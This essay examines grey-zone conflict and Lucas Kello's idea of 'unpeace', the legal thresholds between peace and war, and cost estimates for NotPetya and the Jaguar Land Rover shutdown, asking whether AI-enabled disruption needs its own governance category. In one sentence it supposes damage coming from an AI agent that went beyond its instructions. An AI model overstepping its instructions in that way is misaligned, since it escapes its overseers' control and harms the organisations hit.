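# The grey zone and "unpeace": does damaging but non-violent AI-enabled disruption need its own governance category below the threshold of war?

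## What is the grey zone, and where does war legally begin?

The grey zone is the range of hostile activity between peaceful competition among states and open war. One example is a ship's crew dragging an anchor across a rival's undersea cable and calling it an accident. Most accounts also include intelligence officers breaking into a foreign electricity company's network, or a government secretly paying for forged news stories before another country's election. Chatham House's *Europe still isn’t ready for grey zone warfare* (2026) describes Russia and Iran as intensifying their attacks across the UK and the continent.

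Much of this activity kills nobody and causes no physical damage. Lucas Kello, an international relations scholar at Oxford, calls such rivalry "unpeace" when it does more harm than peacetime competition tolerates. AI systems can now carry out part of it. Whether governments need separate rules for it depends on what people mean by the grey zone and where existing law sets the lines between peace and war.

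### Origin and rival definitions

The term "grey zone" took hold in American military circles in 2015. In March, General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command, warned that such conflicts "defy our traditional views of war" (quoted in SOFREP's *SOF and the Gray Zone*). In September, the command issued a white paper defining the term. Maxwell's *Defining the Gray Zone Challenge* (2015) reprinted the core of its definition, which describes grey zone challenges as competitive interactions, among or within states and non-state groups, that "fall between the traditional war and peace duality". They involve ambiguity about the nature of the conflict and uncertainty about who is taking part and which policies and laws apply.

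The command also called these challenges "perspective-dependent". According to a Government of Canada publication (2023), the white paper classed the fighting in Ukraine in 2015 as war for Ukraine, but one situation can be war to one participant, peace to another and grey to a third. The publication also identifies the weakness of the whole approach, which is that it defines the grey zone only as neither peace nor war. This definition covers a vast range of conduct, and each user can interpret it differently.

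Definitions of the grey zone disagree most about violence. *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* (Diaz, 2026), a crisis manual that the Council on Foreign Relations published in July, defines grey zone attacks as "deliberate but deniable acts of violence" that impose strategic costs without triggering a formal military or diplomatic response. The manual covers infrastructure destruction, industrial sabotage, assassination plots and other targeted violence, and drone harassment. It leaves out cyberattacks and disinformation that have no physical consequences, economic coercion, and "lawfare", the use of legal process as a weapon. Diaz does not deny that these are hostile acts short of war, but excludes them because responding to them requires different tools and legal powers.

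Other writers put those activities near the centre of the grey zone. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence in the Grey Zone* (2025) lists espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation alongside sabotage as threats, according to UK Defence Journal's *MPs warn grey zone attacks now threaten all UK citizens*. Skov, in *Into the Grey* (2025), the report of a research network based at Lancaster University, adds diplomacy and economic coercion. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) treats the grey zone as involving little or no violence by definition, nearly the reverse of Diaz's usage. The essay objects that analysts had applied the term to cases as different as regular troops invading and occupying a whole country and letting Canada buy maritime monitoring devices. It argues that if every non-violent or barely violent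 act belongs in the grey zone, the term means little more than peacetime competition.

The US Congress tried to end the confusion by ordering the intelligence agencies to produce a common vocabulary. After two years of work, the National Intelligence Council produced the *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024). Its definition covers violent and non-violent means if they are coercive or subversive and either break international norms or exploit a lack of them. Its list of possible grey zone activities includes assassination, as well as sanctions that a country imposes to coerce another without approval from an international authority. The council intended the vocabulary to apply to all countries, and the description of sanctions fits much of American and European policy.

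An American statute, reproduced in an appendix to the lexicon, defines the upper edge of the zone differently, by the actor's intent to gain as much as possible without provoking "a kinetic military response by the United States". On that definition, the boundary depends on how readily the United States would retaliate, so the same act of sabotage could leave the grey zone because a new president was quicker to do so.

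Skov regards this looseness as a strength and holds that nobody can define the grey zone in legal, spatial or temporal terms. That may suit historians, whose cases in the Lancaster project run from the Han Empire to the present-day Arctic. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to write rules for the grey zone, because a rule has to specify the conduct it governs. Below, "grey zone" is used in the wide sense, which can include some violence, such as sabotage.

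"Hybrid warfare" originally meant something more violent than the grey zone. *The Evolution of Hybrid Warfare and Key Challenges* (Hoffman, 2017) describes an adversary that fuses conventional weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime on one battlefield. NATO officials use "hybrid" more broadly, for any coordinated mix of military and civilian measures, which brings the term close to "grey zone".

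### Why states stay below the threshold

Major powers have strong reasons to avoid war with one another. Mazarr (2015) studied grey zone campaigns and concluded that states that want to revise the existing order are looking for subtler means because they fear escalation and depend on one another's economies. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) describes the goal as still being the kind of gain, territorial or otherwise, that normally comes with victory in war. Skov mentions a less obvious reason to avoid war, which is that a state that wins and takes territory must then run it.

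Diaz explains how deniability causes delay. Each incident, such as a warehouse fire, looks like a crime, an accident or a coincidence, and the incidents may be months apart, so somebody first has to notice that they belong to one campaign. Only then can analysts start to work out which state is responsible, through layers of hired criminals, civilian ships and unregistered drones, and they often end with a probability instead of proof. By that time the attacker may already have what it wanted. Diaz cites 151 confirmed cases of Russian-directed industrial sabotage in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, counted by two research organisations, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and GLOBSEC.

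Delay can help an attacker even when the suspect is known. In 2023 a dragging anchor severed the Balticconnector, a gas pipeline between Estonia and Finland. The Chinese-flagged vessel implicated in the damage reached Russian waters before the authorities acted. Diaz writes that the authorities had ships but had not agreed on a response.

Grey-zone actions can also be hard to answer because each step is small. Hoffman describes how China uses fishery patrols and a maritime militia in the South China Sea to extend the area it treats as its own, at low risk of greater violence. Strategists call this salami-slicing. A state that judges each step separately may never find one worth a serious response, though it would have fought to prevent their combined result.

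The National Intelligence Council expects grey-zone campaigns to become more frequent and more damaging through 2030, according to its formal intelligence estimate *Conflict in the Gray Zone* (2024). It expects this because China, Iran, North Korea and Russia want to avoid war with the United States, and because there are few enforced norms.

Powerful states and Western states have these motives too. Skov criticises the habit of treating the grey zone as something that foreigners do to the West, and according to the National Intelligence Council's lexicon, Chinese and Russian leaders often see their own actions as copying or countering American ones. Armies also remain necessary. Skov argues that the threat of war keeps a rivalry in the grey zone, because a state that feared no military response would have little reason to stop at sabotage.

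### The legal lines

None of these definitions has legal force between states, and international law has no category called the grey zone. The UN Charter, the treaty that regulates force between states, bases its main rules on "force" and "armed attack" rather than "war". Together with the general law on states' responsibility for their conduct, the Charter's rules form a ladder of legal thresholds.

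| Rung | What it covers | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | Conduct that hurts or offends another state but breaks no obligation towards it | A government expels another country's diplomats |
| Internationally wrongful act | Conduct of a state that breaches one of its international obligations | Police enter a foreign embassy without permission and carry off its files |
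| Use of force | Conduct that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids between states | A government arms and trains rebels who are fighting a neighbouring state |
| Armed attack | The graver act that permits self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter | An army crosses the border and seizes a town |

A more serious wrong also counts as the lesser ones, so an unlawful use of force is also an internationally wrongful act. The categories differ in how the victim state may respond. It may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. Its responses to anything less must be non-forcible, and some of these are lawful only against a state that has itself broken the law.

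The example of the rebels comes from a 1986 case in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contra rebels. The court also held that supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support does not amount to an armed attack. On that reading, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States does not accept that there is a gap between an unlawful use of force and an armed attack.

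There is therefore no single legal point at which war begins, and governments add a political threshold to the legal ones. The best known is NATO's mutual-defence clause, Article 5. As Diaz reports, NATO policy accepts that a hybrid attack can reach the level of an armed attack, but leaves the decision in each case to the victim and then to its allies. Norway has said publicly that it may treat an attack on its critical infrastructure as an armed attack. Such a declaration cannot by itself make a minor act legally grave, but adversaries can see from it where a response becomes likely, and they pay attention to that. Paul Wyatt, a senior official at the UK Ministry of Defence, told MPs in 2025 that adversaries do harm "in a manner they judge is below the Article 5 threshold", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK officials urge stronger deterrence against hybrid threats*.

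Physical damage brings an act closer to the threshold of an armed attack. Diaz judges sabotage, assassination and drone incursions more likely to approach that threshold than cyber operations or disinformation, though none of them reaches it automatically. An operation that empties bank accounts or corrupts public records without causing physical damage is further from the threshold, however large the losses.

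International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, is a separate body of law that governs how the parties fight, including whom they may target, what weapons they may use and how they must treat prisoners. It applies only once an armed conflict exists, and it binds both sides regardless of who started the fighting. Whether a conflict exists depends on the facts, as Diaz notes, not on what a government calls it. If Russian military hackers disable the signalling on a Ukrainian railway as part of the war there, IHL governs the operation. If they do the same to a Polish railway, and no armed conflict exists between Russia and Poland, IHL does not apply and Poland has only the peacetime rules and the ladder.

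Policy documents are an unreliable guide to these legal thresholds. The National Intelligence Council's lexicon describes every armed conflict as protracted and involving widespread force, whereas lawyers generally require long duration only for fighting that involves non-state groups. The lexicon also treats "armed attack" as a synonym for aggression, which blurs the distinction between the two. The council did warn that its vocabulary does not supersede legal definitions.

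### What a separate category would have to do

AI-enabled disruption here means harm to an economy or institution that AI systems materially help to cause, whether or not a state ordered it. The term covers an attack in which a criminal gang uses an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction) to break into a hospital group's billing system and lock it. It doesn't cover an attack in which the gang only used a chatbot to correct the spelling of its ransom note. Although the definition includes harm that no state ordered, every rung of the ladder concerns the conduct of states. If nobody can legally tie the gang to a government, the case belongs to police and criminal courts, unless the country that shelters the gang has failed in some duty of its own.

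A governance category is a class of conduct with its own definition, its own threshold, a set of permitted responses and a body responsible for it. Chemical weapons are one example. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines and bans them, and it requires governments to declare a factory's output of certain industrial chemicals above set quantities. Member states can demand an inspection of a suspected site or take a serious case to the United Nations, and a permanent organisation in The Hague runs the system. The grey zone has nothing comparable. Responsibility is scattered even within the American government. Diaz finds that no single agency combines the warning signs before a crisis, and that there is no standing mechanism to organise a rapid response during one.

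Whether AI-enabled disruption needs its own governance category depends on two questions. The first is whether "unpeace", or a similar concept, would describe what AI-enabled operations have actually done without also covering ordinary crime and competition. The second is whether some harm leaves a victim state without a lawful and usable response that a new category would supply. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. Diaz treats non-physical cyber operations separately from violent attacks, which is some evidence that practitioners already find the distinction useful. But Diaz separates them because non-physical operations have their own response tools and legal authorities, and if those are adequate, a new category would add much less.

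## What does Kello mean by unpeace?

Kello set out the idea in *The Virtual Weapon and International Order* (2017), a theoretical book about how computer attacks affect relations between states. He returned to it in a 2021 article on why Western governments so rarely punish such attacks, and then in *Striking Back* (2022), a book about how they might. The core meaning hardly changes over those five years, but the wording does, and some of the changes would matter to anyone trying to write a rule that uses the term.

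### The definition and its conditions

In *An Uneasy Unpeace* (2018), a review of the first book, Allison quotes Kello's definition of unpeace as "mid-spectrum rivalry lying below the physically destructive threshold of interstate violence", with harmful effects that "far surpass the tolerable level of peacetime competition". "Mid-spectrum" only places the rivalry somewhere between peace and war. The rest of the definition sets three conditions, concerning harm, violence and rivalry, and conduct has to meet all of them.

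To count as unpeace, the harm must exceed what states tolerate from a rival in peacetime. In *Cyber legalism*, Kello (2021) gives economic sanctions as an example of ordinary peacetime activity, so unpeace must do more harm than sanctions. Taken literally, this is a high threshold, because sanctions on a whole economy can do more damage than most hacks. He probably means narrower sanctions against named people and organisations, which he says Western governments usually choose. His examples of rivalry that went too far include North Korea's 2014 attack on the film studio Sony Pictures and Russia's release of stolen Democratic Party emails during the 2016 American election.

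In 2021, Kello made the condition about violence stricter, writing that in unpeace "direct forms of violence do not occur nor are threatened". He uses this condition to separate unpeace from the sabotage, assassinations and special operations that states have carried out throughout history. If a government shut down a neighbour's banks with malware while massing tanks on the border, that would not count as unpeace even if the tanks never moved, because their presence is a threat of violence.

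Finally, the harm has to be part of a rivalry. Kello is less consistent about who the rivals can be. In Allison's summary of the 2017 book, unpeace arises from conflict among both states and non-state actors. Ünver (2017) reports in another review, *Do Trees Fall in Cyberspace?*, that the book also covers accidental escalation and non-state actors who threaten the system of states. The 2021 article is mostly about "interstate rivalry", and private hackers appear mainly as helpers of governments. On either version, a gang's attack that locks a company's files purely for ransom doesn't seem to count as unpeace, because the gang isn't competing with anyone politically.

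The meaning of unpeace also shifts somewhat between a state of affairs and individual acts. Ünver describes it as a state of affairs that decision-makers must learn to live in, where attacks are frequent but rarely destructive enough to amount to war. In 2021 Kello also writes of "acts of unpeace". The acts are what matter for governance, because a treaty can forbid a government to disable another country's banks but can't forbid a state of affairs.

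Kello thinks the concept of unpeace is necessary because war has lost much of its power to change the world. The First World War destroyed three empires. Today, he argues, large states avoid fighting one another, and the wars that do happen mostly uphold the existing order, as when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Disrupting another country's elections or its financial system can now achieve some of the aims of war without fighting.

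Kello published that argument before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, in which a large state tried to change the international order by war. Rosenfield, a former American intelligence officer, points out in *Striking Back*, a review of Kello's 2022 book, that no Russian cyberattack after the invasion had visible military significance in Ukraine. He also complains that Kello concedes the limits of virtual weapons only in the book's conclusion. This evidence weakens the claim that the methods of unpeace now matter more than war, but it doesn't undermine the definition of unpeace, since a kind of conduct can be real and harmful without being the main force in world politics.

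Allison had complained earlier that the 2017 book contained many "coulds" and few "haves". According to the book, small groups could, among other things, take down the entire American electrical grid and disable nuclear submarines. Most attacks on that scale would be too destructive to count as unpeace anyway. The 2021 article is stronger here because Kello bases it on real events.

### What unpeace is not

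Kello distinguishes unpeace from the grey zone in a footnote, although readers often equate the two. Rosenfield, for example, describes "the gray zone between peace and war" as what Kello calls unpeace. Kello regards unpeace as narrower, because its consequences are "not directly violent or fatal". An arson attack on a warehouse can therefore be a grey zone act without being an act of unpeace. The terms also differ on milder acts such as sanctions, which Kello treats as normal peacetime business but the National Intelligence Council's vocabulary places, in some coercive cases, in the grey zone.

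Kello objects that the plainer alternative, "nonwar," conveys only half of the point. Everybody already knows that most cyber conflict stays below the threshold of war. He wants to stress that much of it is also above the threshold of peace, which is why responses designed for peacetime, such as expelling diplomats, seem too weak. The term "nonwar" would not distinguish the Sony attack from a trade dispute.

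His distinction between unpeace and espionage takes more work, because so many cyber operations begin with somebody stealing information. Some scholars regard cyber conflict as essentially a contest between intelligence services, and the contributors to a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review split almost evenly on the question. Kello lists several differences:

- Scale. NotPetya, a piece of Russian malware, disrupted shipping around the world, which is not something that spies ordinarily do.
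- Remoteness. Foreign agents can get inside vital infrastructure on a country's soil without ever going there.
- Actors. Large operations can involve many states and private groups, some with unknown motives.
- The use of stolen secrets. A traditional spy keeps a secret close because it loses value as more people learn it. In a hack-and-leak operation, the thief publishes the material in order to cause political or social harm.

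Only the last of these seems to be a difference in kind, and it is the one Kello describes that way. Spies have always worked at a distance through agents and intermediaries, and the internet lets them do more of it. A government that steals a candidate's emails and publishes them a month before the vote is doing something different, because the theft is only a step towards influencing the public.

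Large-scale secret spying can apparently amount to unpeace too, though the argument about leaks doesn't explain why. Kello's list of damaging incidents includes SolarWinds, in which suspected Russian hackers got into thousands of computers across more than a dozen American federal departments and agencies. He accepts that the hackers were trying to stay hidden, yet he says the cumulative effects of all the incidents on the list breached the peace.

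He rejects the term "hybrid war" under either of two meanings. If it means a mixture of violent and non-violent methods, the violence already makes the situation a war, in law and in politics, and "hybrid" adds little. His example is the cyberattack that interrupted the operations of Georgia's central bank in August 2008, while Russian troops were invading the country. If the term covers only non-violent methods, calling them "war" is misleading. He has the same objection to "warfare during peacetime", a phrase from the Republican Party's 2016 platform. War and peace exclude each other, so no act can be both. He uses "unpeace" for acts that are neither.

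### How he sorts hostile cyber activity

The 2021 article divides hostile cyber activity into three legal categories.

| Category | Kello's examples | The law, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime activity | Online fraud; North Korean theft from cryptocurrency exchanges in South Korea | The victim country's criminal law normally applies, even if the police can't reach the culprits |
| Unpeace | Disrupting a small country's financial infrastructure; leaking stolen material to cause political harm | Few clear guides to how a state may respond |
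| War | An attack that kills people by cutting a city's power or derailing a passenger train; disabling a nuclear arsenal | The UN Charter's rules on force and armed attack |

The examples of war are hypothetical, since Kello says that no cyberwar has happened. He partly credits the law for this, because an attacker knows that a destructive cyberattack would almost certainly bring a response on the scale of conventional war. Operations that support an ordinary invasion, such as the one against Georgia's central bank, also count as war rather than unpeace.

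Kello classifies the North Korean theft as peacetime crime because "the applicability of law—some law—is clear", although he admits that prosecutors may struggle to bring anyone to court. This is surprising because the theft seems to meet every condition in his definition of unpeace, if the sums are large enough. A hostile state robs companies in a country that is its bitter political rival, and nobody gets hurt.

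This reasoning doesn't separate crime from unpeace as well as he needs it to. In the cases he counts as unpeace, breaking into computers is also a crime in the victim's country, and he mentions that Western governments have indicted foreign hackers, including Russian state hackers. If breaking a criminal law were enough to keep an act out of unpeace, very little would be left in the category. He also says that Operation Cloud Hopper, a long Chinese espionage campaign against private corporations on six continents, breached the peace. It is hard to see why stealing a company's secrets for a government should be unpeace if stealing its money for a government is ordinary crime.

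He could fix this by saying that theft for revenue is not really a move in a political contest. The classification would then depend on motive, and a government's motive for stealing money can be mixed or hard to prove. Under his current categories, a government that used AI agents to steal billions from a foreign exchange would have committed a crime under the victim's law, and the size of the loss would not make the theft unpeace.

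### What he leaves open

#### Who sets the tolerable level

Kello comes closest to offering a test for unpeace when he discusses peace. Drawing on the scholar Hedley Bull's idea of an "international society", he holds that states at peace avoid war and also keep their rivalries within acceptable bounds. He adds that such competition is tolerable "because its aims are limited and its means are familiar". This is helpful up to a point, but hacking has become a very familiar means of competition. If familiarity makes conduct tolerable, a state could turn unpeace into peace by continuing to hack for long enough.

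To show that governments don't tolerate the attacks, Kello relies mainly on what their leaders have said. The White House called the Sony hack a serious national security matter, and the president of the European Commission said that Chinese intrusions into European health systems "cannot be tolerated". Those governments then did little. Kello thinks they wanted to respond but did not know how, though a sceptic could conclude that they tolerated the attacks and only complained about them. James Clapper, then the American director of national intelligence, gives Kello some support. He recalled that officials considered a cyber response to North Korea after the Sony hack but that "the lawyers went nuts", and the officials ended up imposing sanctions on some generals. His recollection shows that a government can fail to act without tolerating an attack, but it can't settle the matter for every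 government on Kello's list.

These are also Western leaders, and Kello says that he focuses on Western states. Other governments draw the line elsewhere. According to Rosenfield, Kello himself argues that the Kremlin sees nothing wrong with hack-and-leak operations. Yet Russia denounces foreign money for its opposition parties as a violation of its sovereignty. Such funding is non-violent and political, but Moscow refuses to tolerate it, so it counts as unpeace if each victim sets its own level. Kello surely doesn't want that result. A strategist advising one alliance can accept a level set by the victim, but an international rule would need one that both sides could recognise in advance.

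#### How to count cumulative harm

The case for unpeace depends heavily on cumulative harm. Kello says that the cumulative effects of the incidents he lists were worse, politically or economically, than "even some isolated acts of conventional war". This compares the sum of many hostile acts with single acts of war, and he offers no unit for adding the harm from a leaked email archive to the harm from a stalled shipping company. Ünver raises the more basic difficulty that cyber events often have no clear beginning or end and that specialists don't agree on what counts as one incident.

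Deciding which incidents belong together is just as hard. Kello presents the 2007 attacks on Estonia's financial systems, the 2008 attack on Georgia's central bank and the operations against Ukraine from 2014 as parts of one Russian effort to undermine confidence in NATO and the European Union. But the Georgian attack accompanied an invasion, so this campaign includes an episode that he elsewhere classifies as war. He doesn't say whether a mostly non-violent campaign still counts as unpeace when part of it accompanies an invasion.

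Accumulation also makes the upper boundary hard to draw. Kello treats it as an open question when an attack that slowly degrades critical infrastructure becomes a use of force. If an attack reduced a water system's capacity by one per cent each week, there might be no single day on which anyone would say that force began.

By the time of *Striking Back*, cumulative effects had become central to Kello's advice. The University of Oxford's *Dr Lucas Kello releases new book* describes the book's basic premise as responding to a series of attacks and their combined effects rather than to each attack. In the 2021 version of this strategy, the victim may set the threshold of total harm wherever it wishes. That gives the victim flexibility but doesn't show anyone else where the threshold is.

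#### Whether indirect deaths and broken machines count as violence

The footnote on the grey zone excludes consequences that are "directly" violent or fatal. That word suggests that an operation could indirectly cause deaths and still be unpeace. Suppose that malware locks a hospital's records and a patient dies in an ambulance diverted to another town. That death would be indirect. But another footnote in the same article treats a cyberattack that kills people by disrupting a city's power supply as a matter for the UN Charter's rules on force. Those deaths would also be indirect, because they would result from heating or medical equipment stopping. Kello may think that the number of deaths matters, or how easily the attacker could foresee them, but he gives neither as a test.

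Whether unpeace includes damage to property is just as uncertain. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware aimed at an Iranian nuclear plant, destroyed almost 1,000 of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Kello gives this as an example of a non-violent alternative to war, but elsewhere calls it disputable whether the operation was a use of force. His definitions also differ on this point. Unpeace is "not physically violent" in one passage of the article, while in another it is harmful action whose physical harm "does not rise to the level of war", which would allow for some property damage. The first, stricter definition fits his reason for separating unpeace from sabotage, and it is preferable if the term is to remain narrower than the grey zone.

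### Leonard's wider use of the word

Mark Leonard, the director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a book called *The Age of Unpeace* in 2021. In an interview with Camblin, also titled *The Age of Unpeace*, he called the word a resurrected Anglo-Saxon term that people working on cyber issues had begun to use for a grey zone of intelligence gathering. Kello carefully distinguishes unpeace from both the grey zone and intelligence gathering.

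Leonard writes about connections between countries in general. Countries linked by trade, finance, migration, infrastructure, international law and the internet can use each of those links to hurt one another. He compares them to a divorcing couple who fight over the children, the dog and the holiday home, the things that once held them together. On this view, a government that cuts off a neighbour's gas, or sends migrants to the neighbour's border to extract a concession, is engaged in unpeace as much as one that hacks a bank.

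Kello and Leonard share an intuition that the absence of declared war hides a great deal of harm, but Leonard drops most of the limits that define Kello's concept. He includes sanctions, which Kello uses as the mark of normal peacetime rivalry. He also includes physical coercion, such as coast guards taking over atolls in the South China Sea and Russia sending "little green men", soldiers without insignia, into Ukraine. His concept covers deaths as well. He told Camblin that such conflicts hurt and kill many more people than conventional wars, and that trade wars had left hundreds of thousands of people killed, out of work or without medicines.

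That last total shows the problem with so broad a concept, because it adds deaths and lost jobs together. Leonard had hoped to produce an annual figure for the people killed or harmed, but found no good way to compare such different kinds of injury. He also said that when people can turn any form of contact into a weapon, the tools of conflict are the same ones they use for work and leisure. His version of unpeace may be useful for describing an era, but a rule based on it would affect most of foreign economic policy, so "unpeace" below always has Kello's narrower meaning.

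### Extending the concept to AI

Kello developed unpeace to explain cyber conflict, so applying it to AI extends the concept. His University of Oxford staff profile, *Lucas Kello*, does list "Artificial intelligence and algorithmic conflict" among his research interests, and OxTalks, the university's events listing, named him as a speaker at a February 2026 discussion of AI in defence, foreign and security policy. His one publication since 2023 with AI in its title is about national capacity and diplomacy, not hostile operations. In that paper, *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and three colleagues compare how prepared 193 governments are to use AI. They find that preparedness is spread across several regions and is associated with better digital government, without clearly causing it. They cite Kello's two books for the point that a state can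 harm itself more by governing a powerful tool badly than by not having it.

In one respect, the definition is easy to extend to AI, because none of its conditions depends on the technology used. The 2021 article already mentions "bot-assisted, and algorithmically enhanced maneuvers" in public debate. If a government floods a rival's election with forged recordings, it makes no difference to the definition whether they were produced by a hundred employees or by one employee with a language model.

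The condition about rivalry makes it hard to extend unpeace to AI-enabled disruption, which need not serve any rivalry. The disruption might come from a criminal group or from an AI agent that went beyond its instructions, and the damage can be serious whoever is behind it. When a cyberattack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, Kello told The Record that it was "an economic security incident", a judgement about the effect on Britain that didn't depend on who the attackers were. Whether an attack counts as unpeace does depend on who is behind it. A gang that sends AI agents into a port's booking system for ransom could do more economic damage than the Sony hack did, but this would be an act of unpeace only if the gang was also serving somebody's political rivalry.

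## Is unpeace a better description than its rivals?

Besides a workable definition, Kello needs evidence for his claim that the incidents on his list did more political or economic damage than some isolated acts of war, but he gives no cost figures. If he is wrong, there is less reason to separate this conduct from ordinary rivalry. Other scholars have explained the same conduct without his term, and some of their accounts are more useful for predicting what states will do next.

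### What three disruptions cost

An isolated act of war can do fairly little damage. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, the United States lost an aircraft worth well over $100 million, and nobody died. A whole war does far more damage. The World Bank and its partners estimated the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion as of the end of 2024, and that figure leaves out the dead. Kello's claim concerns only the low end of this range, so a serious disruption should pass the test easily.

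#### Estonia, 2007

The attacks on Estonia don't pass that test, as far as anyone can tell. In late April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots broke out, and for about three weeks attackers flooded the websites of ministries, newspapers and banks with junk traffic so that ordinary users couldn't get through. Hansapank, the country's largest bank, estimated its own losses at about $1 million. No authoritative figure exists for the whole country, and one would be hard to produce because much of the harm was lost time, such as an hour without online banking.

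Estonian ministers blamed Russia, but nobody proved that the Kremlin had ordered the attacks. An Estonian court convicted only one person, a local student, who paid a fine. Kello himself calls the attacks unsophisticated. He thinks they matter as "a virtual demonstration shot" that pushed cyber threats up many governments' agendas, which is a political effect rather than damage.

#### NotPetya, 2017

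NotPetya is much better evidence. In June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence hid the malware in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. The malware spread by itself from Ukrainian offices through the networks of multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018.

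The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg in 2018. The White House did not publish how it reached the figure. Greenberg also listed the losses of six large companies, which add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total is an official estimate of what everyone else lost. The company figures are uncertain too, since Greenberg listed Merck's loss as $870 million but Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The true total could be several billion dollars lower, but even then NotPetya would have cost far more than a drone.

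NotPetya is an awkward example of unpeace. Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, and Kello counts operations that support an invasion as war, so the damage inside Ukraine may count as war. The malware also damaged countries at peace with Russia, but the hackers may not have intended this. It hit Russian companies too, including the state oil firm Rosneft.

#### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

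Hackers broke into the network of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025, just before the company was due to send new vehicles to dealers. It shut down its computers, and its main British plants stopped making cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that grades the severity of cyber events, estimated the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It said the attack appeared to be the most economically damaging cyber event to hit the country.

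The centre built the estimate from a model of lost production. Each week of stoppage cost the company's British factories £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs they still had to pay, or £540 million over five weeks. The centre assumed production would then recover in a straight line from 8 October to early January 2026, and added the cost of rebuilding the computer systems. It used the same production assumptions for the suppliers, nearly a thousand of which sell directly to the company, with thousands more further down the chain. More than 5,000 organisations lost money from the attack on this one company.

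Most of the £1.9 billion therefore depends on assumptions about recovery and about other firms. The centre fixed its estimate on 17 October, when the recovery had barely begun, and some of its information was anecdotal. It also left out the company's overseas operations and foreign suppliers, so the worldwide loss was probably higher. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, puts the cost to the company itself at about $350 million for the financial year. That is well below the modelled loss from the stoppage alone, presumably because the two figures measure different things.

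No state has been held responsible for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed it and posted screenshots of the company's internal systems, which suggested that the attackers were young Western criminals. In June 2026, the New York Times reported that British and American investigators had traced the breach to Russia, according to The Star's *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (2026). The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack* (2026) notes that the investigators still could not say whether the hackers were working for the Russian government.

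Kaiser thinks the timing, the unusually sophisticated ransomware and the apparent lack of a ransom demand are good reasons to suspect the Kremlin (Muncaster, 2026, *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*). The lack of a demand is weaker evidence than it sounds. The company's security chief at the time told Muncaster that the intruders asked him within the first 24 hours not to involve the police, and that his team never contacted the intruders. An extortion attempt could begin that way, and these hackers may never have got as far as naming a price.

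In the newsletter *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, however, Uren (2026) is "highly skeptical" that the Russian government directed the hack, because Russian state hackers are occupied with a war. Uren describes a range of possible relationships between criminals and the state: the criminals may have no link to it, have its protection as long as they hurt its adversaries, or attack a particular company on its orders. Al Carns, a former British defence minister, said at a private event in July 2026 that a state had sponsored the attack, but added that he was not relying on an official assessment. When his remarks became public in late October, the British government had still named nobody and said that its investigation was continuing, according to Pressorg24's *Россию подозревают в масштабной кибератаке на Jaguar Land Rover*, a Russian-language summary of a report in The Telegraph.

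Kello therefore can't yet use this expensive shutdown as an example of unpeace. It was a crime if the hackers were ordinary criminals, and unpeace if the Kremlin chose the target. If the Kremlin merely tolerated the hackers, the shutdown has no clear place in his definition, because he doesn't specify how closely private hackers must be tied to a state's rivalry. The British government also hasn't publicly accused any state, so Kello lacks the official protest he relies on in other cases.

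He is right about financial damage, but only because his test is easy to meet. NotPetya alone meets it, and the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown would too if someone showed that a state was involved. Nobody has a comparable figure for political damage. For example, there is no accepted way to measure how much of Americans' distrust after the 2016 election came from Russian leaks and propaganda and how much was already there.

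### Is it just spying?

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University, thinks scholars already have the theory they need. His essay opens the roundtable that Chesney, Smeets and colleagues published as *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*. He describes an intelligence contest as a competition over information in which rival services try to steal secrets, protect their own and corrupt the other side's data. They also use what they steal, try to weaken the other side's morale, institutions and alliances, sabotage its intelligence work, and position themselves for a possible war.

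If this view is right, most operations will be secret, and the contest will have no decisive end because there is always more to know. Governments will also prepare to attack each other's infrastructure far more often than they attack it, since an attack risks a military crisis. When Rovner wrote, the record fitted these predictions fairly well. News of direct sabotage was infrequent, and foreign hackers seemed to be laying the groundwork for attacks on American infrastructure without carrying them out.

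Kello's main reply is that hack-and-leak operations differ in kind from espionage. This is a good objection to a narrow idea of spying but not to Rovner's, which already includes secret campaigns to undermine a rival's institutions. On Rovner's account, publishing a candidate's emails is a familiar job for an intelligence service.

Kello's argument from scale is stronger. The roundtable's contributors disagreed about whether scale changes the nature of the activity, and Michael Warner, a historian at US Cyber Command, argued that it does. The editors, Robert Chesney and Max Smeets, suggest that operations may become harder to hide as they grow. NotPetya, for example, left ships stuck outside ports, which was visible even while the people behind it could hide their names. If Chesney and Smeets are right, Rovner's theory will fit large operations worse than small ones.

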